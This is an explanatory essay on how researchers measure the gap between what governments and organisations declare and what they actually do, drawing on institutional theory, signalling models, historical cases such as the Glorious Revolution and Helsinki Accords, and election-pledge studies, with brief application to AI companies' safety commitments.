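# Telling declared intentions from actual institutional change, in governments and in AI companies

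## Declarations, formal rules and practice

Governments, companies and other organisations often announce that they will change the way they work, but their institutions may then change a great deal, a little or not at all. Even formal rules can give a misleading picture of practice. For example, the Soviet Union's 1936 constitution guaranteed citizens freedom of speech and of the press. In the two years after its adoption, the political police arrested more than a million people, many of them for "anti-Soviet agitation", an offence that covered remarks critical of the government.

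Political scientists have several ways to measure the gap between what governments declare and what they then do. The same problem now arises with AI companies, which publish safety commitments but keep most of their internal records closed. In both cases, measuring the gap requires distinguishing between declarations, formal rules and practice.

### Institutions, rules and practice

A declared intention is a public statement by a government or organisation that it will do something or bring something about. In everyday speech, an institution is a body such as a parliament or a university, but political scientists mostly use the word for rules. The economist Douglass North (1993), in *Economic Performance through Time*, defined institutions as "humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". He included formal constraints such as laws, informal ones such as norms and conventions,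 and the way people enforce both. He compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players. A government that founds an anti-corruption agency has therefore created an organisation, but it may not have changed the rules that officials follow.

A regime is the set of rules and practices that determine who holds political power and how it is used. The definition includes practices because countries with different formal rules can be governed in similar ways. In a 2003 working paper, *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, the political scientists Gretchen Helmke and Steven Levitsky give an example from Kathleen Collins's research. After the Soviet collapse, the Kyrgyz Republic set up a semi-liberal democracy and Uzbekistan set up an autocracy. Clan networks subverted the formal rules in both countries, and Collins judged that by the end of the 1990s they had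 converged on the same type of regime, run by clans.

The formal rule (de jure) is the content of a constitution, law, treaty or written policy. Practice (de facto) is what officials or staff regularly do, regardless of the text. The gap is the measured difference between the two. In *Mind the Gap*, Voigt (2020) considers the constitutional gap huge in many countries.

Scholars disagree about which rules count as formal. Helmke and Levitsky (2004), in *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, count a rule as formal if people create, communicate and enforce it through channels widely accepted as official, and they include the official rules of corporations. Hodgson (2025), in *Formal and informal institutions*, finds this too vague and would reserve the word for rules that the state could, as a last resort, enforce by law. A company's written safety policy is therefore formal under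 the wider definition but informal under Hodgson's, unless something gives it legal force. The wider definition is more useful for comparing text with practice, since anyone can check conduct against a written policy, whether or not a court would. Hodgson's distinction matters for working out what happens to a company that ignores its own policy.

Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation. Her paper *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (2011) distinguishes rules-in-form, which are written down, from rules-in-use, or working rules. Working rules are the ones people would cite if fellow participants asked them to justify their actions. She argued that the two sets are consistent under the rule of law. Elsewhere, people may work to evade laws that the state tries hard to enforce.

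Under this definition, regular behaviour alone does not make a rule. In an example Helmke and Levitsky borrow from Daniel Brinks, people take off their coats in a restaurant because they are warm, but they take off their hats in church because others would object if they did not. Only the second behaviour follows a rule. Corruption is likewise an institution if superiors organise bribe-taking and expect it of their staff. But when badly paid clerks each take bribes because nobody checks, it is a common response to low pay, and a pay rise might end it.

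The legal scholar Daniel Cole (2017), in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, thought that Ostrom had said too little about how laws become working rules, and he sorted laws by how closely they match those rules. Some laws coincide with the working rule, as with the minimum age of 35 for presidents of the United States. Others combine with a norm. American motorists tend to drive about five miles an hour above the posted limit, so most of them break the law, but predicting their speed still requires knowing the limit. Other laws have no effect on conduct. In Shasta County, California, Robert Ellickson found that ranchers and their neighbours shared the cost of fencing under a norm of neighbourliness. Almost none of them knew which fencing law applied to their land, and neither did the local lawyers. How common each relation is remains an open question,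 and Cole warns against generalising from a few well-known cases.

### From statement to outcome

Several steps separate an announcement from its effect on people's lives:

statement → formal rule → practice → outcome

The outcome is what the practice helps to produce, such as cleaner rivers or fewer deaths at work. Any step can fail to lead to the next. American Prohibition, which Cole uses to show how rules at different levels interact, tested every one of these connections.

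Campaigners had called for an end to the drink trade. The Eighteenth Amendment, in force from January 1920, banned the production, transport and sale of alcohol, and Congress added details and exemptions in the Volstead Act. The campaigners' demand became a formal rule, but it could have failed at this stage. President Woodrow Wilson vetoed the act, and it became law only because two-thirds majorities in both chambers overrode him. The rule was also narrower than the hope of a dry nation, because private possession and drinking stayed legal.

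Compliance with Prohibition was high at first. Then a black market grew, its suppliers corrupted the police, and consumption climbed back towards its old level. Even where the ban changed practice, by driving lawful brewers and sellers out of business, it handed their trade to organised crime, whose "families" fought each other over it. Public disenchantment with these results led to repeal in 1933.

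None of this shows that anyone broke a promise. A member of Congress who promised in 1917 to vote for a ban, and did so, kept that promise whatever the gangs did afterwards. Whether a promise has been kept depends on which link it refers to. If a minister promises a law on workplace safety, she keeps her promise when the law passes. If she promises 500 more inspectors, the payroll shows whether she hired them. If she promises fewer deaths, the death figures are relevant, but they also depend on the business cycle and on employers she does not control. It is as easy to credit the ministry wrongly as to blame it wrongly, because deaths may fall in a recession even if it has hired nobody.

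Practice can also depart from a formal rule without anyone breaking the law. Cole cites case studies by Vivien Lowndes and Steve Leach of Britain's Local Government Act of 2000, in which local authorities overwhelmingly carried out the reform in ways that kept total change small. North observed that a state can change its formal rules overnight while norms usually change only gradually, which is why countries that copy the laws of richer ones get different results from them. A researcher who looks a year after a reform may therefore record a gap that later closes, but a gap can also last for generations. The Fourteenth Amendment guaranteed Americans the equal protection of the laws in 1868. According to Cole, that clause went virtually unenforced for the rest of the century, and the last official segregation in the South survived until the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965.

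### Change with and without new text

Much institutional change does not begin with a declaration. The British Labour Party wanted to abolish the House of Lords when it was founded in 1900, but it never has. Instead, the Liberals curbed the chamber's powers in 1911, the Conservatives added life peers in 1958, and Labour removed most of the hereditary members at the end of the century. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, opens with this case because these small changes together turned a bastion of the aristocracy into a significant defender of civil liberties. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four types of gradual change.

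| Type | What happens | Effect on the text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Old text goes, new text arrives | Market institutions overtaking state-controlled ones in China |
| Layering | New rules join the existing ones | Old text stays, new text arrives | A voucher option added to a system of neighbourhood schools |
| Drift | Circumstances change and nobody updates the rules | None | Japanese electoral districts left alone as people moved to the cities |
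| Conversion | People apply the existing rules to new ends | None | The YMCA's move from a religious mission to community work |

Drift and conversion change how a rule works without changing its text. Drift comes from inaction. In Japan, the Liberal Democratic Party helped keep itself in power by declining to move parliamentary seats to the growing cities, so rural votes came to count for more than urban ones even though the districts stayed the same. Conversion takes effort, and Mahoney and Thelen describe a process close to it in the enforcement of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. To get the act passed, its supporters accepted a weak Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts read the law broadly, and the result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

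Layering is easier to detect, but only for a researcher who reads beyond the original law. Because Social Democrats defended public pensions, European conservatives could not dismantle them. They instead added voluntary private schemes, hoping these would grow over time. A researcher who read only the public pension statute would find little sign of this strategy.

Mahoney and Thelen also predict where each type of change will tend to occur, based on whether defenders of the status quo can block change and how much discretion a rule leaves to those who interpret and enforce it. Where defenders have strong power to block change, the rules are unlikely to be rewritten openly, so reformers resort to layering if the rules are tight, while loose rules tend to drift. Where that power is weak, displacement is more likely under tight rules and conversion under loose ones. If this is right, silent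 change is most likely under loosely worded rules, which is a reason for researchers to be wary of commitments that leave the people who made them plenty of discretion.

### Unwritten rules beside written ones

When practice departs from the text, people are often following an unwritten rule. Helmke and Levitsky classify unwritten rules by whether the formal rules around them are effective, and whether the people who follow the unwritten rule have aims compatible with what the formal rules would produce. In their 2004 article, the second criterion is instead whether following the unwritten rule leads to much the same outcome as following the formal one. The four types are the same in both versions.

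Complementary informal rules exist where the formal rules are effective and both sets of rules serve compatible aims. The customs of the United States Senate, such as courtesy and specialisation, fill gaps in its written procedure, and the chamber could hardly operate without them. Accommodating rules arise where the formal rules are effective but people dislike the results. The coalition that governed Chile after the dictator Augusto Pinochet inherited a constitution that it could not amend and that created an overly powerful presidency. Its leaders informally agreed to share power, which softened the constitution's effects without violating its letter.

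Where formal rules are weak, unwritten ones may compete with them or stand in for them. Robert Price found that most civil servants in Ghana expected to lose standing in their communities if they put office rules above the duty to find jobs for relatives. These rules compete because nobody can obey both. In Mexico in the 1990s, the electoral courts had little credibility, so the government and the opposition National Action Party settled disputed elections by private agreement. Helmke and Levitsky call such arrangements substitutive because they achieve what the formal rules were meant to achieve. The agreements lost their appeal as the courts became more credible.

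Counting breaches is a poor way to judge whether a formal rule is achieving its purpose. A check against the written law would flag the Ghanaian civil servants but not the Chilean presidents, who broke no article by consulting their partners. It would also flag the Mexican negotiators, even though they were doing the courts' work.

A perfect match between text and practice can also mislead. For decades Mexico's constitution gave Supreme Court judges life tenure and limited presidents to a single six-year term. Presidents from the ruling party, the PRI, regularly replaced judges anyway, but they always left office on time. Since they could ignore or amend other articles at will, they probably left more because of the party's own norm of rotation than because of the constitution. Under Helmke and Levitsky's scheme, that norm would count as complementary and the term limit as effective, even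 though the limit may have had no force of its own.

Miloš Brunclík (2025) argues in *More than Informal Institutions?* that constitutional conventions, the unwritten rules that govern relations between offices of state, can acquire features of formal law over time. Some conventions interpret the constitution or fill its gaps, while others modify or contradict it.

### Did they mean it, did they do it, did it work?

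People who argue about broken promises often mix up three questions: whether the actor meant the promise, whether the actor carried it out, and whether it worked.

Records seldom show whether a government or company meant what it declared. Archives and leaked letters may reveal what individuals thought, but each organisation contains many individuals. Mahoney and Thelen note that an institution need not reflect the goals of any one group. It may be the unintended result of a conflict, or a compromise between people who agreed on the means but wanted different things from it, so there may be no single intention to discover. Conduct is also weak evidence of motive. An organisation that adopts a policy for show and changes nothing, a practice sociologists call decoupling, leaves much the same evidence as a sincere reformer who ran out of money. Motives, in turn, are a poor guide to results.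 Alan Jacobs, whose research Mahoney and Thelen summarise, found that Franklin Roosevelt chose to finance Social Security from contributions to fend off populist demands for reckless expansion. Decades later, the same provisions protected the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it.

Records are most useful for checking whether the actor did what it declared. Statutes, budgets, staff lists and court judgments show whether a law passed, whether money moved and whether officials applied the rule. For this to work, the promise has to be specific enough to check, the conduct has to leave a trace, and somebody outside the organisation has to see it. Working rules often leave no trace. Ostrom warned that many of them are unwritten and that the people who follow them may not think of them as rules. A survey of a random sample will not reveal them. The researcher has to spend time on site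 and learn which questions people can answer without feeling threatened.

Records provide only part of the evidence needed to judge whether a rule worked. A register of workplace accidents can show that deaths fell after a safety law came into force. To credit the law with the fall, a researcher must also estimate how many people would have died without it, usually by studying comparable places or periods that had no such law.

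## How much a declaration reveals before anything is done

When a government announces a reform, observers have no new practice to check yet. How far the announcement should change their expectations depends mostly on how likely a government with no intention of reforming would be to make it. If such a government would be just as likely to make it as one that intends to reform, observers learn nothing about intentions from the announcement.

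### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, is not bound by it, and the listener cannot check it. Such talk can still inform. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can each call out which side they will take, and each has reason to believe the other because neither wants a collision. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes. When speaker and listener want the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own behaviour alone. When their interests are exactly opposed, talking leaves neither better off than babble would.

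Most governments that announce reforms to lenders or voters share some of their audience's interests but not all of them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation. A sender knows a fact that matters to both sides, and a receiver hears the sender's message and then acts. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true one.

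A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose a government knows what share of a reform it will carry out, from 0 to 1, and a lender thinks every share equally likely. The lender wants to give aid that matches the share, while the government wants aid that exceeds it by 0.1. If the lender believed exact figures, the government would overstate them, so the lender cannot believe them. But the lender can still believe two vague messages: "a little" for shares below 0.3 and "a lot" for shares above it. The lender then gives aid at the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A government at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so it is indifferent between the messages. At any other share, the government does better by sending the true message.

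If *b* is the excess the government wants, the dividing line between the two messages falls at 0.5 − 2*b*. The line reaches zero at *b* = 0.25, where no message carries any information. A third message is possible only if *b* is below one-twelfth. A promise may therefore be vague because a listener who knows the speaker's motives might not believe a precise one, rather than because it was carelessly drafted.

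### Signals that cost something

Listeners learn more from a declaration if making it would hurt an insincere speaker more than a sincere one. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that employers could learn about a worker's ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able people found it easier to complete. Suppose a reputation for reform is worth 10 to any government. If a real reformer would lose 4 by making a certain announcement and a pretender would lose 15, only reformers will make it. If both would lose 4, both will make it, and observers won't be able to tell them apart by it.

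The same idea shaped thinking about military threats. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces it to the 1950s, when the United States needed other countries to believe it would fight for its interests around the world. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that states could make such commitments more credible by tying their own hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes this from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty they will face only if they back down, such as the anger of voters at home. They sink costs when they spend money at the outset, for example by mobilising troops.

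A minister who promises 500 more safety inspectors could tie her hands or sink a cost. She ties her hands if she publicly stakes her job on the number, provided that somebody would make her resign for missing it. That gives her a new reason to hire the inspectors, and may push even a half-hearted minister to follow through. She sinks a cost if she spends heavily on a launch campaign. The campaign gives her no new reason to hire anyone later, so it is informative only if a minister who was bluffing would have been less willing to pay for it.

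Many real actions both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing is possible in his model, though not in models where a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands, so an expensive gesture does not guarantee sincerity.

### Working out what an announcement is worth

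Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief. Suppose that 30% of governments in some group are real reformers and that 90% of real reformers announce their reform. If 60% of the others announce one too, the chance that an announcing government is a real reformer is:

(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 39%

Out of 1,000 such governments, 270 reformers and 420 others make the announcement. Hearing it should raise an observer's estimate of the chance of reform from 30% to about 39%, so reform is still less likely than not. The table shows what happens if governments have more to lose by announcing.

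| Kind of announcement | Real reformers who make it | Others who make it | Chance that an announcer is a real reformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Costly for pretenders only | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| Equally off-putting to both | 45% | 30% | 39% |

How much an announcement reveals depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates of announcing, which is 9 to 1 in the second row but only 1.5 to 1 in the others. The conclusion also depends on how common real reformers are to begin with. If only 10% of governments were real reformers, the announcement in the second row would raise the probability that a government is one to just 50%.

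These figures are invented, and the hardest one to estimate in a real case is the share of insincere governments that would make the announcement. An observer can look at how often similar governments made similar announcements and then did nothing, which requires records of past promises and whether they were kept. The same rule applies to governments that stay silent, although silence is harder to interpret.

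### Promises that their makers will later want to break

An announcement can be sincere and still predict little, because the speaker's interests may change before it is time to act. Economists call this time inconsistency. A king who borrows for a war may intend to repay, but once he has spent the money, repayment brings him nothing except the chance to borrow again.

The prospect of future loans is sometimes enough to make a ruler repay. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that it isn't enough when rulers fear for their survival and stop caring about future loans. Suppose a king owes £100,000, and access to credit, which he would lose by defaulting, is worth £12,000 a year to him indefinitely. If he discounts the future at 10% a year, that access is worth £120,000 today, so he repays. If war raises his discount rate to 25%, it is worth only £48,000, so he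 defaults. Lenders who foresee this will be wary of lending to him even in peacetime.

England's early Stuart kings gave lenders good reason to be cautious. In 1617, James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown later cut the rate to 8% without their consent and did not repay them until 1628.

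North and Weingast argue that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which William and Mary replaced James II, made the Crown's promises credible by limiting what it could do alone. The king now needed the consent of Parliament, which represented the wealthy, to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on long-term loans. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's permission. Parliament's motives were no better than the king's, but it shared power with the Crown and the courts, so it could not easily abuse its new position.

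They cite government borrowing as evidence. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s.

The main historical objection is that lenders took far too long to respond. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved with Dutch rates, so some of the later fall may have had little to do with English institutions. Britain also borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well.

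Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that the amount lent is a better test than the interest rate. A lender who distrusts a king may charge him more, but will mainly limit the size and length of the loan, because a higher rate gives the king more reason to default. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but had £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715. War explains part of this growth, but probably not all of it. Loans authorised by Parliament averaged about 5% of the Crown's annual income under Charles II, with no increase during his war against the Dutch. In 1699–1700, after William's war with France had ended, they came to 46%. When Cox separates long-term from short-term loans, he finds that interest rates also responded promptly. The rate on long-term debt fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% by 1699, and short-term rates fell by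 less.

Cox also disagrees with North and Weingast about what changed. Parliament had proclaimed its rights in the Petition of Right of 1628, without success, and the tax provisions of the 1689 Bill of Rights mostly repeated old claims. But Parliament now granted William the customs revenue for only six months, then for another six, and then for periods of one to five years. By Cox's estimate, the revenue that Parliament could threaten to cut off was worth 7% of the Crown's annual income under James II and 69% under William and Mary. With that much income at risk, the king could no longer afford to ignore Parliament's claims.

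The broader claim that 1688 made private property secure is weaker. *1688 and all that* (Hodgson, 2016) argues that English property rights had been relatively secure since the 13th century and that the pressures of war drove the financial changes. It also cites the historian Anne Murphy, who found that investors had to demand credible commitments from the government. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that lenders trusted the Crown with much more money once Parliament controlled its income, but it is hard to separate that trust from the demands of war.

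Financial markets are an unreliable guide to whether institutions have changed. Sussman and Yafeh (2000), in *Institutions, reforms and country risk lessons from Japanese government debt*, studied Japanese bonds traded in London between 1870 and 1914, while Japan was building a modern state. Investors did not respond immediately to most of the new institutions, but they treated the bonds as safer after Japan adopted the gold standard, a rule they understood well.

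### Why organisations announce what they do not do

An organisation may announce a policy mainly because other people expect it to have one. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that schools, hospitals and government agencies must look legitimate to survive, especially where outsiders cannot easily judge their results. They therefore adopt the departments, programmes and procedures that society regards as proper. A hospital needs accepted treatments, and a university needs certain departments even if few students enrol in them.

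These structures often fit the work badly. General rules suit some cases and not others, and different outsiders make incompatible demands. Enforcing every rule would expose these contradictions, so managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague, avoid collecting data on results and turn inspections into a formality. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Outsiders often cooperate by not looking too closely. Promising reform can also ease the tension for a while, but Meyer and Rowan considered it only a partial solution because it concedes that the present arrangement is inadequate.

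A declaration can differ from practice without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff who believed in the formal structure often worked hard behind the scenes to make things run. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where firms responded locally, without company-wide coordination, some gaps were intentional and others unplanned.

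A policy can also fail after people put it into practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, separate policy–practice decoupling, in which staff do not follow the policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which they follow it but it does little for the goal. A factory that never holds its required safety training shows policy–practice decoupling. If it trains everyone but the accident rate stays the same because the course covers the wrong hazards, that is means–ends decoupling, and the factory would still pass a compliance audit. Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling the more common and more consequential problem today, because organisations face growing pressure to show that they follow their policies. They warn that monitoring activities that do little for the goal makes organisations more complex, keeps them in perpetual reform and diverts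 resources from their core goals.

The development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews applied similar ideas to states in *Looking Like a State* (2013). They borrowed the term isomorphic mimicry from biology, where some harmless snakes have the colouring of venomous ones. A government can copy the laws and organisation charts of a country whose institutions work without gaining the ability to do what those institutions do. Donors encourage this when they pay for visible forms, such as a new procurement law, since a government can pass a law much faster than it can train and protect honest officials. Even if the imitation is sincere, a weak agency that takes on demanding tasks before it can perform them may collapse under what they call premature load bearing. In terms of the Bayesian example, paying governments to adopt a form makes its adoption less informative,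 because more governments that cannot or will not use the form also adopt it.

Invitations to election observers show how a signal that is risky to fake can lose its value. In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011), the political scientist Susan Hyde argues that honest leaders began inviting foreign observers to show that they were honest, and that cheats at first had good reason not to. As foreign governments came to reward observed elections with aid and recognition, more leaders issued invitations, until refusing looked like admitting fraud. Cheats then invited observers too, hoping to go undetected or be criticized only mildly. Some misjudged the risk, as Panama's ruler Manuel Noriega did in 1989 when he admitted a delegation led by the former US president Jimmy Carter, who publicly denounced the count as fraudulent. An invitation is now weak evidence of a leader's honesty, although the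 observers' report may be much stronger evidence.

### Can a false declaration bind its author?

A leader who makes a declaration in bad faith cannot fully control what other people do with it. Hyde found some evidence of this in Armenia's 2003 presidential election, where observers chose polling stations almost at random. In the first round, the incumbent's vote share was about six percentage points lower at the stations they visited than at the others. Their presence most likely prevented some of the fraud, although he still won re-election.

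The usual example of a false declaration that later became binding is the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in 1975. The Soviet leadership wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return it agreed to language on human rights that it did not intend to honour at home. Daniel Thomas's *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) argues that this language helped to bring down communist rule. Soviet newspapers printed the text. In 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to document violations, and in January 1977 Charter 77 cited the accords in its demands in Czechoslovakia. Western governments then raised the violations at follow-up conferences.

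There is strong evidence that people invoked the Helsinki Final Act, since they quoted it and named organisations after it. It is less clear that they needed it. In December 1965, demonstrators in Moscow had already called on the state to respect its own constitution, and Charter 77 also relied on two United Nations human rights covenants that Czechoslovakia had ratified. These cases support the idea that citizens can use empty promises against those who made them, but they also suggest that the Helsinki text was less special.

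The evidence that the accords restrained the governments is much weaker. Soviet police arrested Orlov in 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp followed by five years of exile. By 1982, the authorities had jailed or exiled so many members of the Moscow group that the rest disbanded it. Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed only in 1989, after years of economic trouble and after Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the local regimes. Thomas's argument allows that the activists may have contributed indirectly by changing what reformers like Gorbachev wanted, but that effect is hard to separate from the other causes.

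Comparing countries also does not settle whether signing the Helsinki Accords mattered. Romania signed and remained one of the most repressive states in Europe until its violent revolution in December 1989. Albania was the only communist state in Europe that refused to sign in 1975, and its regime fell within about two years of the others. Signing was therefore not enough to restrain a government or necessary for its fall, though it may have made a difference elsewhere. Scholars also tend to study Helsinki because the story ended dramatically. A fair test would include declarations that nobody invoked and separate the effect of signing from governments' reasons for signing.

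## Turning promises into items that can be tested

Researchers who study election pledges list every checkable promise in a party's manifesto and then find out what happened to each one, so they do not have to rely on famous cases such as the Helsinki Final Act. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) did this in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* for over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. An open preprint by Thomson and colleagues describes the method in more detail and covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns.

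### What counts as a pledge

In this research, a pledge is a statement that commits a party to one specific action or outcome, where evidence can clearly show whether it happened. Coders first look for language of commitment, such as "we will" or "we promise to". Softer phrases such as "we support" also count if the party backs the action without reservation. Coders then check whether anyone could gather that evidence.

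The manifesto sentence "We will cut the basic rate of income tax from 20% to 15%" is a pledge because anyone can look up the tax rate at the end of the government's term. The preprint contrasts such pledges with "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families", which is worded just as firmly. Coders treat that sentence as rhetoric and leave it out because no law, budget or statistic could prove that a government had failed to respect families. They would keep "We favour a basic rate of 15%", despite its weaker verb, because the tax rate can still be checked.

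Under this narrow definition, researchers judge success by the party's own words. Some researchers prefer a broader definition that also includes promises a party could keep in several ways, such as helping first-time buyers. That covers more of the manifesto, but the researcher then has to decide how much help is enough.

### Scoring what happened

Depending on the pledge, specialists on each country look for evidence in legislation, ministerial decrees, budgets, official statistics or earlier research. They then score the pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled. If the government in the tax example had cut the rate only to 17.5%, the pledge would count as partially fulfilled.

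Three parties formed a coalition in the Netherlands in 1994. The Labour Party had promised to raise welfare payments in line with private-sector wages, while the Liberals had promised to freeze benefits at their 1994 levels. The coalition could hardly have kept both promises in full. Labour partly kept its promise, which meant the Liberals failed to keep theirs.

A pledge to pass a law counts as kept once the law passes, so a high score may be weak evidence of what officials did afterwards.

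### How often coders agree

To test the definition, nine researchers independently coded part of the Canadian Conservative Party's 2008 manifesto. Together they identified 99 pledges, and on average any two of them agreed on 74% of these. In a separate test, seven researchers scored the fulfilment of 40 pledges, five chosen at random from each of eight countries, and pairs gave the same score 93% of the time.

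Finding a promise seems harder than judging whether a party kept it, although the two tests are not equally demanding. In the test of finding promises, a statement that only one of the nine researchers had picked out counted as a disagreement for every pair. In the test of judging them, a country specialist had already collected the evidence and gave everyone the same file. Two teams that had to find their own evidence would probably agree less than 93% of the time. Agreement on what counts as a pledge was also higher within several of the country studies, ranging from 80% in Ireland to 94% in Sweden.

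Coders who disagree about which statements count as pledges can give the same party different scores. If one coder lists 100 pledges and finds that the party kept 60, the party scores 60%. If another coder adds 20 looser statements to that list, of which the party kept five, the score falls to 54%, though both coders agree about everything the government did.

### How many pledges governing parties keep

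The preprint reports how many pledges parties kept at least partially after entering government:

| Pledges by governing parties | Number | Kept at least partially |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 countries | 8,547 | 59% |
| United Kingdom | 575 | 86% |
| Sweden, single-party minority governments | 129 | 87% |
| Sweden, majority coalition | 135 | 68% |
| Promises to keep things as they are, all countries | 755 | 89% |

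Promises to leave things alone are easy to keep, but they are too few to explain the overall result. Excluding them lowers the fulfilment rate from 59% to 56%. Both figures include promises kept only in part, because the Italian and Spanish studies did not separate partial from full fulfilment, so the share kept in full is lower.

Parties that govern alone keep more of their promises than parties in coalitions. The preprint reports the difference in odds, meaning the chance that a party keeps a pledge divided by the chance that it does not. After allowing for economic growth, the government's time in office and other factors, the odds were 66% lower in majority coalitions than in single-party majority governments, and 72% lower in minority coalitions. (The preprint's text gives 76% for majority coalitions, but its odds ratio of 0.34 corresponds to 66%.) The share of pledges kept falls by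 less than the odds. If a single-party government keeps 80% of its pledges, its odds are 4 to 1, and cutting them by 66% gives 1.36 to 1, or about 58% of pledges kept.

Single-party governments without a parliamentary majority kept about the same share of their pledges as those with one. Within coalitions, the prime minister's party kept more of its pledges than its partners did, but controlling the relevant ministry made no clear difference. The gap between single-party governments and coalitions remained in a simple comparison of governments within the same country, but it was no longer statistically significant with further controls.

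### What happens to the losers' promises

A government may do what it promised for reasons that have nothing to do with the promise. Opposition parties' pledges give a rough idea of how often this happens, because these parties weren't in power to carry them out. In Germany, 45% of opposition pledges came true at least partly. Some matched a pledge by a governing party, and others were uncontroversial measures that any government would have passed. Governments also borrow popular ideas from their opponents.

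Suppose a governing party keeps 60% of its pledges, while 45% of a comparable opposition party's pledges come true. Winning office would then account for about 15 of those 60 percentage points, assuming the opposition was powerless and the two parties' pledges were equally difficult.

Opposition parties' pledges are an unreliable baseline for judging governing parties' promises, because opposition parties can still hold power and may make different kinds of promises. In the United States, the party that lost the presidency often held a majority in Congress. Germany's Christian Democrats, in opposition until 2005, led enough state governments to block many bills in the upper house. *What Welsh Parties Promised When Everyone Knew Who Would Win* (Arnold, Dewgun and colleagues, 2026) examines manifestos from Wales between 1999 and 2021, when Labour always came first. Labour's pledges concentrated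 on public services and spending, while its opponents devoted much more space to constitutional reform. If opposition pledges are harder to carry out, the baseline is too low and makes governing parties' promises look more effective than they were.

### What the scores leave out

One objection is that a party can escape the test by being vague. Ntounias, Schneider and Thomson argue that parties are deliberately ambiguous, because a vague statement fits many later policies and voters are unlikely to notice when a party breaks it. Parties have not become entirely vague, though. Vestergaard (2026), in *Why all these promises?*, estimates that the share of manifesto sentences containing a policy commitment rose from about one in ten in 1984 to one in five in 2019. Vestergaard's definition of a commitment is wider than a testable pledge, so this does not show that testable promises also doubled.

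A party that makes three safe pledges among hundreds of vague sentences can score 100%, and the same could happen when researchers score the promises of AI companies. It is better to report how much of a document the test covers than to score the vague statements too, because those scores would depend on what each researcher thought "respect for families" required.

Pledge counts also give a minor administrative change the same weight as leaving the European Union. *Which Promises Actually Matter?* (Mellon, 2021) used a survey experiment to measure how central voters thought different promises were to the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto. Weighting the pledges by these answers lowered the party's score by 21 percentage points. EU promises counted seven times as much and immigration promises six times as much, while miscellaneous administrative promises lost more than half their weight.

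That is a large correction, but it comes from one manifesto at a time when one issue dominated British politics. Voters' priorities are also only one way to weight promises. A change to how the state appoints judges may matter a great deal to a country's institutions even if few voters care about it. Researchers can publish weighted and unweighted scores together, so readers can see whether a party kept its small promises and broke its large ones.

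A high score would also mean little if parties promised only what was easy. Thomson and colleagues reply that scores were lower in coalitions and when growth was weak. If parties made only easy promises, they would promise less when they expected to share power or face a weak economy, and their scores would stay about the same. Parties also make promises they have little prospect of keeping. The US Republican Party regularly pledged a constitutional amendment to ban abortion, which would have needed unrealistically large majorities in both houses of Congress. Such pledges reassure loyal supporters and give a party something to concede in coalition talks.

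This reply shows that parties do not fully adjust their promises to what they can deliver, but not that a typical pledge is ambitious or that it changed what the government did. Research on treaties faces the same difficulty when governments agree only to what they already intended to do.

### Why voters think politicians break their word

In 31 of the 33 countries covered by an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that the politicians they elect try to keep their election promises. This low opinion is hard to reconcile with pledge research, which finds that governing parties keep most of their pledges at least partially. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, though, because the survey question was about effort and pledge research measures results.

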